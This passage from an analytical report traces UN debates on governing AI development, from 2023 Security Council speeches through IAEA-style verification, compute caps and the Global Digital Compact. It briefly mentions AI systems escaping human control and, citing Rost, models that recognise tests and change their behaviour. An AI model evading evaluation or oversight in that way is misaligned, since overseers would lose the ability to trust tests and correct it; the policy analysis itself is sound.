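Cleverly said that AI should be "safe and predictable by design" and announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. France spoke mainly about disinformation, cyberattacks and peacekeeping.

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described his government's domestic work, including voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks and a White House meeting at which President Biden reminded companies of their responsibility to make safe systems. In the Security Council, the United States was willing to discuss when and how to act against governments or non-State actors that misused AI. His firmest statement was a limit on use: "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people." He did not mention existential risk or comment on the entity Guterres had proposed.

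China's representative, Zhang Jun, came closer than any other permanent member to the idea of restraining development. He wanted to prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that risks beyond human control did not occur. He said that humankind should have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments" and that leading technology companies should avoid "developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences".

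Zhang did not specify what the pause button would stop, who would press it or what would make a moment critical, so it is not clearly a conditional halt. He mentioned it in the same sentence as testing AI throughout its life cycle, so he may have meant only that people should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Under this scale's test for vague wording, his request belongs at step three.

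Other parts of Zhang's speech would make a shared limit harder to agree on. He wanted countries to be free to govern AI in line with their own conditions, and he accused "certain developed countries" of maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. If the Chinese government held this view, it would probably suspect that an American proposal to cap training was meant to do the same.

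Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy doubted that the subject belonged in the Council. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and security, and he read out its reply, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats. He nevertheless concluded that the AI shared his view that attempts to connect AI in general with threats to peace and security were "somewhat artificial". He said experts should first assess the risks, which was likely to take years.

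Polyanskiy said, "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI." No other member rejected Guterres's idea so directly. Other states could found an agency by treaty without Russia, but Russia's opposition made it unlikely that the Council would create or empower one.

### The elected members

Mozambique was the only member to link a treaty to existential risk. Its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, described concerns that AI was advancing so fast that "it may no longer be safely controllable", and said this caution was warranted. He said that if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states would need to negotiate a treaty to "govern and monitor its use".

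Like a conditional halt, Gonçalves's proposal would take effect after a danger sign. But it would start negotiations, which can take many years, and developers could continue training throughout. Even the finished treaty, as he worded it, would deal with the use of AI.

Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework without waiting for such evidence. Its representative, Hernán Pérez Loose, also raised the problem of alignment, which he described as ensuring that AI's discoveries serve people and do not destroy them. But he said "the question cannot be whether or not we support the development of artificial intelligence", because AI had already developed at breakneck speed and would continue to do so.

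Brazil's Sérgio França Danese thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter, since most AI was civilian. He considered the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana similarly argued that the process should not belong to the Council alone, because "without global consensus it would be difficult to limit the flourishing of AI technologies". However, the Assembly could not make such a limit binding.

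The remaining speeches touched only briefly on the pace of development. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late" but warned against overregulation that would hinder innovation. Malta observed that companies and governments were racing to be first and concluded that governance had to develop "at a comparable pace", which would mean making rules faster rather than slowing the race. Gabon asked for greater control over the development of new technologies but did not specify what kind. Albania mentioned the warnings about AI's risks to civilisation but called the people who made them "more alarmist".

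### No call for a pause and no outcome document

None of the speakers on 18 July asked for a pause, a moratorium or a cap on computing power, and the Council adopted no resolution or presidential statement. More than two weeks before the meeting, Security Council Report had already anticipated no outcome, so the lack of a text does not mean that members tried to agree on one and failed. The UN press service, in the headline of its summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, described the delegates as calling for an "ethical, responsible governance framework".

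Guterres told the Council's members that he was convening an advisory board on AI, a step that did not require the Council's approval. The board would report on the options for global governance by the end of 2023.

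## What an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would do

When Guterres said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, he did not say what it would regulate. The IAEA checks whether states keep promises they have made elsewhere, mainly in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It does not decide who may build nuclear weapons. An AI agency would need a similar treaty to set the limits it checks.

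### How the IAEA checks a state's nuclear material

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. States accept them by signing agreements with the agency, which then works in a yearly cycle, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. In outline, a case can go through four steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the designs of its nuclear plants.
2. Inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA likens this to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a plant's books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to verify that it is really there. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
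3. If inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states.
4. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

When a state's accounts of its nuclear material show a shortfall, inspectors look for an explanation before concluding that the state has broken its promises. Some material stays behind in pipes and equipment, where operators can only estimate the amount.

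The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

- 8 kg of plutonium.
- 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235).
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (below 20%).

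A state may legally own many times these amounts, provided that inspectors can account for the material. The agency also estimates how fast a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, so plutonium needs more frequent checks.

Even the IAEA's figures for a "significant quantity" of nuclear material are disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. On that view, 1 kg of plutonium would be a significant quantity.

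Iran's case illustrates the last two steps. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites.

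The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board did not vote to report Iran until 9 September 2026 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either could veto any action by the Council. The agency can suspend its assistance to a state, ask for materials back and suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot force a state to stop.

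### The limit comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III obliges each of these states to accept IAEA safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verification of the fulfilment of its obligations". India is a member of the IAEA and has nuclear weapons, but it never joined the NPT, so it has made no Article II promise for inspectors to check.

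The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the NPT, but it already had some promises to check. States that received nuclear material or equipment through the agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose. The agency could also apply safeguards to other deals if the parties asked. A limit can therefore begin as a condition of supply, before a general treaty exists.

If governments gave an AI agency inspectors but set no treaty limit on AI development, the inspectors might discover that a company was training a model ten times larger than any before it. They could publish that fact and object if the company had ignored a safety standard. But they could not report a breach of a limit on development, because there would be none.

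A close copy of the NPT would not necessarily slow the leading developers either. The treaty defines five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold Security Council vetoes, and lets them keep their weapons while they negotiate on disarmament. If an AI treaty exempted the countries that already had frontier AI, it would hold back newcomers while the United States and China continued developing it.

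The NPT also protects every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A limit on AI development would have to apply to peaceful projects too, since people could lose control of a system a company had built for office work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer precedent. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for fifteen years, even for power stations, and the IAEA verified compliance. The United States left the deal in 2018.

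### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A treaty on AI development would need something to measure. Many proposals use computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, but they can know beforehand how much computation the company plans to use.

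A commonly cited threshold is 10²⁶ operations. It comes from a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report larger training runs. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Neither prohibited training runs above its threshold, but only imposed extra duties such as reporting and testing.

Suppose that a treaty did forbid any larger run. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, might achieve 40% of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The number of chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations follows in three steps:

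- 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days.
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips.

A company could therefore reach the limit with about 29,000 chips in 100 days, or with 14,500 chips in 200 days.

#### What an inspector could learn

An inspector could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 29,000 of them would draw about 40 megawatts, which should be visible in the site's electricity use.

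The count would also give an upper bound on how much computation the site could have done. At full speed, 5,000 of these chips could perform only 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The inspector could conclude, without seeing any of the company's code, that nobody had completed a forbidden run there in that time.

At a site with 29,000 chips the upper bound is 2.5 × 10²⁶, so an inspector could not tell by counting the chips whether they had been used to train one large model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions. The inspector would need records of how the chips had been used.

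Researchers have suggested ways to get such evidence without exposing a company's secrets. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Inspectors who counted the chips at one site would not learn whether the company had done part of the same training run elsewhere or had a secret data centre. They also would not learn what the finished model could do. The treaty would also have to define an "operation", because many AI chips do about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers.

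Inspectors would have to work quickly. A company could finish the run in this example between two annual visits, so the agency would need continuous monitoring or notice of each run in advance. The IAEA's Board took fifteen months to report Iran, which would have been long enough for four such runs in a row.

#### How better algorithms would erode the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap on training computation would allow increasingly capable models. The table applies hypothetical efficiency gains to the same example.

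| Efficiency gain | Operations for an equally capable model | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 30 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 960 |

If training became ten times more efficient, a company could train the forbidden model with a tenth of the permitted computation, and inspectors would find no violation even if they counted every chip correctly.

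States could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but it would then apply to more developers. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would already be below the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for the 2023 model GPT-4. Belfield would raise the threshold over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold makes sense for deciding whom to supervise, but a cap meant to stop capabilities from growing would have to fall. Belfield concedes that the approach would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly.

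States could also restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The agreement would combine controls on chips with restrictions on research that advances frontier AI. The paper lists 28 ways to verify the research restrictions. It notes that researchers need computation to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, both of which should make such research easier to monitor. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, in which case monitoring the human experts would probably achieve less.

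### Designs for an AI agency

Like the IAEA, Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and shared access. National regulators would do much of the work. At first they would require companies to give notice of frontier training runs. Later they might require a risk assessment, and eventually they might require companies to get permission before starting a run. The agency would make the national rules consistent and check that governments and companies followed them.

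A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield modelled this on Article III of the NPT, which forbids exports of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. Withholding chips could work because many steps in making them each depend on only one to three companies worldwide, and because chips soon become outdated, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

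Neither institution would necessarily limit development. Belfield writes that the agency "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development but rather to promote it", while making sure companies do it safely. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another, but it could not tell them whether Chinese companies were observing a cap.

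Other designs start with the two leading powers, the United States and China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how they could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. Robinson (2025), as summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), wants the UN to convene an international agency and the two countries to begin talks immediately to establish an initial version by 2028. Both designs aim to reassure rivals, because a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

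A less intrusive proposal from 2023, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international body certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits them for air safety. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators. Governments might find this easier to accept, but it would rely on each government to catch violations by its own companies, even if it wanted those companies to win.

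*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the IAEA as a model because the agency combines inspections with technical help. Technical help would give more countries a reason to join an AI agency. Most have no frontier developers to inspect, so they would gain little from an agency that only carried out inspections.

### Objections and replies

Private companies build most frontier AI, and a state that joined an AI treaty would have to make its companies admit inspectors. The NPT's safeguards similarly cover all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, whoever carries them out. Some critics doubt that an agency of states could control private companies. Belfield expects rules on frontier AI to concern only five to ten of the largest companies, so there would be few to inspect.

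Companies might still persuade governments not to sign. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield therefore suggests inspecting only the largest data centres, and perhaps limiting inspections to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering. The IAEA's statute already forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. These precautions address the worry about secrets, but a company might also oppose inspections because it does not want an enforceable limit.

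Another common objection is that AI is software, which people can copy. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield replies that although the finished model is intangible, training it takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

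This reply is convincing for a limit on development, because inspectors could act before there was anything to copy. It is much less convincing for a limit on who may have or use a model. The IAEA checks whether any plutonium is missing, but that kind of check would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the thief leaves the original in place.

The lack of an agreed danger threshold is a harder problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Some recent models can also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost concludes that an agency that ignored this difference would copy the IAEA's form without the knowledge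 its inspections depend on.

Belfield argued in September 2024 that governments did not need to agree on the danger first, because testing each new generation of models would provide the evidence. Rost's point about tests weakens that argument. It is a bigger problem for a conditional halt than for a compute cap, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what a model can do. For a cap, states would only have to agree on a number, and the IAEA has worked for decades with thresholds for nuclear material, called significant quantities, that some experts reject. However, a cap would stop some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

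Nuclear safeguards also took decades to develop. The IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on the model for today's inspections until the early 1970s. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the agency sought broader powers, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states may still decline to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI is advancing too fast for governments to take that long again.

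Belfield accepts that building the institutions could take "years or decades" but argues that governments had already begun, through national AI safety institutes and international summits. But Rost reports that the United States has since withdrawn from commitments to joint testing and that the network of institutes has weakened. A better reply to the concern about delay is that states can found an agency quickly if they want to. The IAEA's statute came into force nine months after a conference approved it, although giving the agency strong powers took longer.

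Any such agency would be weak at detecting secret projects. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on governing solar geoengineering, finds that IAEA safeguards have worked well for material that states declare and less well for undeclared activity, typically because states refused to let inspectors in. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that the IAEA's discoveries in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers. Satellites could probably find a 40-megawatt data centre, but many legitimate data centres are that large, and a photograph would not show what the chips inside were computing.

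The NPT also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a state could give notice, wait three months and then legally begin the training run the treaty had forbidden. Other states could still refuse to sell it chips, which is an advantage of tying the agency to an export agreement like Belfield's.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may be a better precedent than the IAEA for combining a limit with inspections. In a single treaty, it bans chemical weapons, including their development, and establishes an agency to check for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Vermeer's comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found no perfect model among them.

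### What support for "an IAEA for AI" could mean

On the scale of endorsement, support for such an agency could mean anything from step two to step five, depending on what its inspectors would check:

- **Limits on use (step two).** The most literal copy of the IAEA would check that nobody diverted civilian AI to forbidden military purposes. Companies could make the civilian systems as capable as they liked.
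- **Safeguards or oversight (step three).** The agency would set standards, inspect data centres and report on risks while development continued. Belfield's agency would begin here.
- **A conditional halt (step four).** Regulators would have to refuse permission for a training run if the developer could not show that the risk was acceptably low. Belfield's national rules might eventually go this far, with the agency checking that governments applied them.
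- **A moratorium or compute cap (step five).** The agency would verify a ban on training runs above a fixed size, as in the example of 10²⁶ operations.

A speaker who supports an AI agency without describing its powers belongs at step three, because a comparison with the IAEA implies at least monitoring. Such a speaker might even want AI to advance faster, since the IAEA is meant, under its statute, to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity.

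More detailed proposals can also stop short of a halt. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither the United States nor China signed the request. The thresholds resemble the trigger for a conditional halt, but crossing one would lead only to a meeting, and developers could continue training while governments talked. The request therefore belongs at step three.

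## The Advisory Body's report and the Global Digital Compact, 2023 to 2024

Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, on 26 October 2023 for one year and asked it to consider whether the world needed a new AI agency. Under its terms of reference, reprinted in an annex to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Body was to submit a first report by the end of 2023 on the options for governing AI internationally. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, could make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency".

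The terms also required members to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". This did not forbid them to propose a limit on development, but it did little to encourage such a proposal.

### Members and consultations

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, whom Guterres chose from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

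The members included Zeng Yi, who had briefed the Security Council that July, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Both had publicly asked for a pause by signing the institute's letter. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, a company whose training runs the letter was meant to stop, was also a member. The final report represents "a majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether a minority wanted something stronger.

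The Body held 18 "deep dives" on subjects from agriculture to religion, with more than 500 expert participants. It also received over 250 written submissions, and its members met governments and other groups more than 40 times. Three of the deep dives dealt with peace and security and one with open-source AI and the direction of the technology, but none had frontier AI or loss of control as its stated subject.

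### The interim report's ladder

The Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after it first met. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, puts its length at thirty pages. Instead of choosing a model for an institution, the members listed seven functions that somebody might need to perform internationally. They arranged them by "institutional hardness", from the easiest to set up to the most demanding:

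1. Scanning the horizon for new developments and building scientific consensus.
2. Making different countries' rules compatible with one another and with international norms.
3. Mediating between standards and between frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Helping people develop and use AI, for example through liability rules and cross-border testing of models.
5. Collaborating on data, computing power and talent.
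6. Reporting and peer review.
7. Developing norms and holding countries and companies to them.

The United Nations' press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) describes the upper levels in stronger terms. It lists monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and "developing binding accountability norms".

A limit on development would depend on the top two levels, because somebody would have to set the limit and check that developers kept to it. Governments could put the first five in place without slowing development. The fourth and fifth would probably speed it up, at least in countries that lacked the means to build AI.

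The Body then asked for comments. Some international and civil society organisations wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Respondents were more cautious about the hardest functions, which by then included verification and enforcement. They said that states would first have to take on treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers over AI as a technology. The point about treaties is sound, since even the IAEA mainly checks promises states have made elsewhere.

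### Seven recommendations

The final report appeared on 19 September 2024. In it, the Advisory Body complained of a "global governance deficit". It had looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The Body made seven recommendations:

- **A scientific panel** of independent experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. It would also issue special reports when new risks emerged.
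- **A policy dialogue** would bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules. They could also share, voluntarily, information about serious AI incidents.
- **A standards exchange** would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, and identify gaps. The Body had counted 117 AI standards from the main international organisations, but found no agreed definition of terms such as "safety".
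- **A capacity development network** would link training centres around the world and give researchers access to expertise, data and computing power.
- **A global fund** would help countries that could not afford these things. The Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
- **A data framework** would set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
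- **An AI office** in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General. It would be small and would concentrate on civilian AI.

None of these would limit development. The panel and the dialogue belong to the lower rungs of the ladder, and the network and the fund would help more people train models. The Body preferred a future of many small and medium-sized models to one of ever larger models from ever fewer companies, and hoped to make it more likely by helping smaller developers, without restraining larger ones.

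The Body suggested "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" as an early topic for the policy dialogue, which the AI office would support. Such talks could have been a step toward a conditional halt, which would need an agreed threshold. The Body did not say what should happen when a system crossed a threshold.

### The survey of experts

The Body also commissioned a survey of how experts saw the risks. UN staff ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received 348 responses from 68 countries. Half the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. A little over a third reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

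The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. The survey then asked about 14 kinds of harm, including these:

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
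| Inequality from the concentration of control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-State actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control came second to last. The question covered only the period to late 2025, so someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The ranking therefore doesn't show that the experts thought loss of control unlikely or unimportant, and 42% is quite a high figure for such a short period.

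The answers also varied by region. On a scale from 1 to 5, concern about unintended autonomous actions averaged 2.95 among respondents from the Western group and 3.28 among the rest. The difference is modest, but if loss of control were mainly a worry of rich countries, one would expect the Western average to be higher.

The Advisory Body called the sample "strong" and "balanced", and it was more international than most, but it was not random. The UN invited people from its own networks and the Body's and added others through referrals, so it probably reached many who already favoured a UN role. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

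About 74% of respondents also expected technical change in AI to accelerate over the next 18 months, and 30% expected a substantial acceleration. None of the multiple-choice questions covered whether anyone should slow it down.

### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The Body did "not currently recommend" an international AI agency. It had found in its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states did not have "much appetite" for "an expensive new organization". It preferred to propose what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

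Some people told the Body that they expected boundless opportunities from AI, and others that they feared unemployment, division or even extinction. The Body said it could not tell which of these futures would come about, so it concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities.

Governments' reluctance to pay is a good reason to expect they would not found an agency in 2025, but it has no bearing on whether one was needed. Uncertainty about the future is not clearly a reason to wait either, since people often set up inspections because they are unsure how dangerous something is.

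The Body made a more substantial argument when it questioned the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear energy involves specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to use it, whereas AI is "an amorphous term" and has a very wide range of applications. The Body also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

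This argument is persuasive about inspections for military uses of AI, but less persuasive about a limit on development, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of costly chips. The Advisory Body partly acknowledged this in a footnote, where it noted that any given AI system becomes cheaper over time but the cost of the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", was rising.

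#### When a stronger institution might become necessary

The Body did not rule an agency out. It thought that states might need a more robust institution, with the powers it had just declined to recommend, if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". It suggested three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

- The prospect that somebody would develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems.
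- The deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state.
- Signs of "superintelligence", which the Body did not think any system of 2024 showed.

These resemble the danger signs that would trigger a conditional halt, but if one appeared, governments would only discuss creating an institution. Companies could keep training models in the meantime, as they could under Mozambique's 2023 proposal to the Security Council.

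The thresholds are also vague. The Body did not suggest how to measure them or who would decide whether AI had reached one. Signatories of the pause letter could have argued that the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems already existed in March 2023.

The Advisory Body warned that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, governments that waited for a threat to appear might respond too late. It proposed a "watching brief", in which the scientific panel could commission research on such threats and governments could report incidents to one another in the policy dialogue.

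That would give warning, but it would not speed up the response. The precedent the Body itself described is discouraging, because limits on chemical weapons took 94 years to grow from the Hague Convention of 1899 into the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

The Body thought that an agency, if states created one, could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance with international obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. This position belongs at step three of the scale of endorsement.

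### Pauses, compute thresholds and red lines

In its final report, the Advisory Body did not discuss a pause or moratorium on AI development or propose a threshold for the computation used to train a model. It often mentioned computing power, but as something poor countries lacked. It noted that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country.

The members almost certainly knew of these ideas. Two had signed the pause letter, and Artigas had led Spain's part in negotiating the European Union's AI Act, which has a computation threshold. The Body cited the 2023 statement on extinction in a footnote. When it compared AI with nuclear energy, it remarked that "then, as now", leading scientists were among those who called most ardently for a limit on the new technology, but it did not consider whether they were right.

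The Advisory Body did discuss red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. For weapons, it considered it essential to identify "clear red lines delineating unlawful use cases", including reliance on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. It urged states to follow up on Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026. These are limits on use, which is step two of the scale.

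The Advisory Body was much more tentative about development. It recalled that biologists had accepted limits on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975. These limits required stronger containment for riskier experiments and essentially prohibited some for which nobody could guarantee containment. The Body also mentioned the continuing restrictions on human cloning, and suggested that AI research might eventually need a similar red line.

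The DNA precedent is closer to a pause than the Body made clear. In 1974, before the rules existed, leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments. They lifted the moratorium for most of the work the following year, after agreeing on safeguards. It worked partly because the field was small and most researchers worked in universities, whereas the companies building frontier AI have billions of dollars at stake.

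The plainest mention of a limit on development is in a footnote about the policy dialogue. The Body wrote that participants might debate a "hardening" of global governance, such as "prohibitions on the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems". Such a prohibition would apply whatever the system's intended use, and regulators would need a way to judge before training whether people could control the finished model. The Body offered this only as a topic for debate, so this does not count as endorsing any step on the scale.

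### Two General Assembly resolutions

While the Advisory Body was working, the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in general, both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

The United States led resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. It defines an AI system's life cycle as starting before design, so it clearly covers development. The measures it encourages states to support are step-three safeguards: testing systems and reducing risks during design and development, as well as before deployment.

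Its firmest clause calls on states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody can operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". Bachelet had wanted states to ban the first group in 2021. The second group is broader, since a system might be lawful in principle and still pose undue risks in practice.

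Some advocates of slower AI development might apply the second part to frontier AI. If people lost control of a powerful system, their right to life would be at risk, and that risk is arguably undue. However, the clause covers only the "use" of such systems, so a company could still train a model, find that it posed undue risks, keep it off the market and begin training a larger one. The Assembly also did not specify who decides whether a risk is undue.

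China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. It deals with capacity-building, or helping countries, especially developing ones, gain the skills, infrastructure and technology they need for AI. It also calls for fair and non-discriminatory business conditions, echoing the complaint by China's representative at the Security Council in 2023 that certain developed countries were obstructing other countries' technology.

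The United States and China were willing to support each other's resolutions, but these required little of either country. The American resolution stressed safety and human rights, and the Chinese one stressed access to the technology. Both governments wanted AI to spread. A compute cap would have been much harder for them to support, because it would have applied mainly to companies in their own countries.

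### What reached the Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Diplomats from Sweden and Zambia had led the negotiations. Like the resolutions, the Compact is not binding. The last of its five objectives covers artificial intelligence.

The Advisory Body had published its final report only three days earlier, so the negotiators cannot have rewritten the Compact in response to it. But they had the interim report and Guterres's 2023 policy brief, and knew roughly what the Body would propose. The section below compares what the experts wanted with what governments accepted at about the same time.

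| Advisory Body | Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Kept |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Kept, but with no set frequency |
| Standards exchange | Reduced to a call for standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | Reduced to general support for partnerships and training |
| Global fund | Reduced to a request that Guterres suggest voluntary financing |
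| Data framework | Replaced by a working group on data governance |
| AI office | Broadened into a proposed office for all digital technology |
| Possible agency and red lines for AI research | Absent |

In the Compact, governments kept the proposals for sharing knowledge almost unchanged and weakened those that would have cost money. The panel is to carry out "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", according to *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments left the details of the panel and the dialogue to further talks, which ended in August 2025 with the resolution that established both.

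States also committed to promoting "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. This is the Compact's most relevant commitment on frontier AI, because human oversight is the opposite of loss of control. But it does not require anything to stop if oversight fails, which puts it at step three. The Policy Innovation Lab, a research group at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, describes the Compact's approach to AI as "balanced, inclusive, and risk-based".

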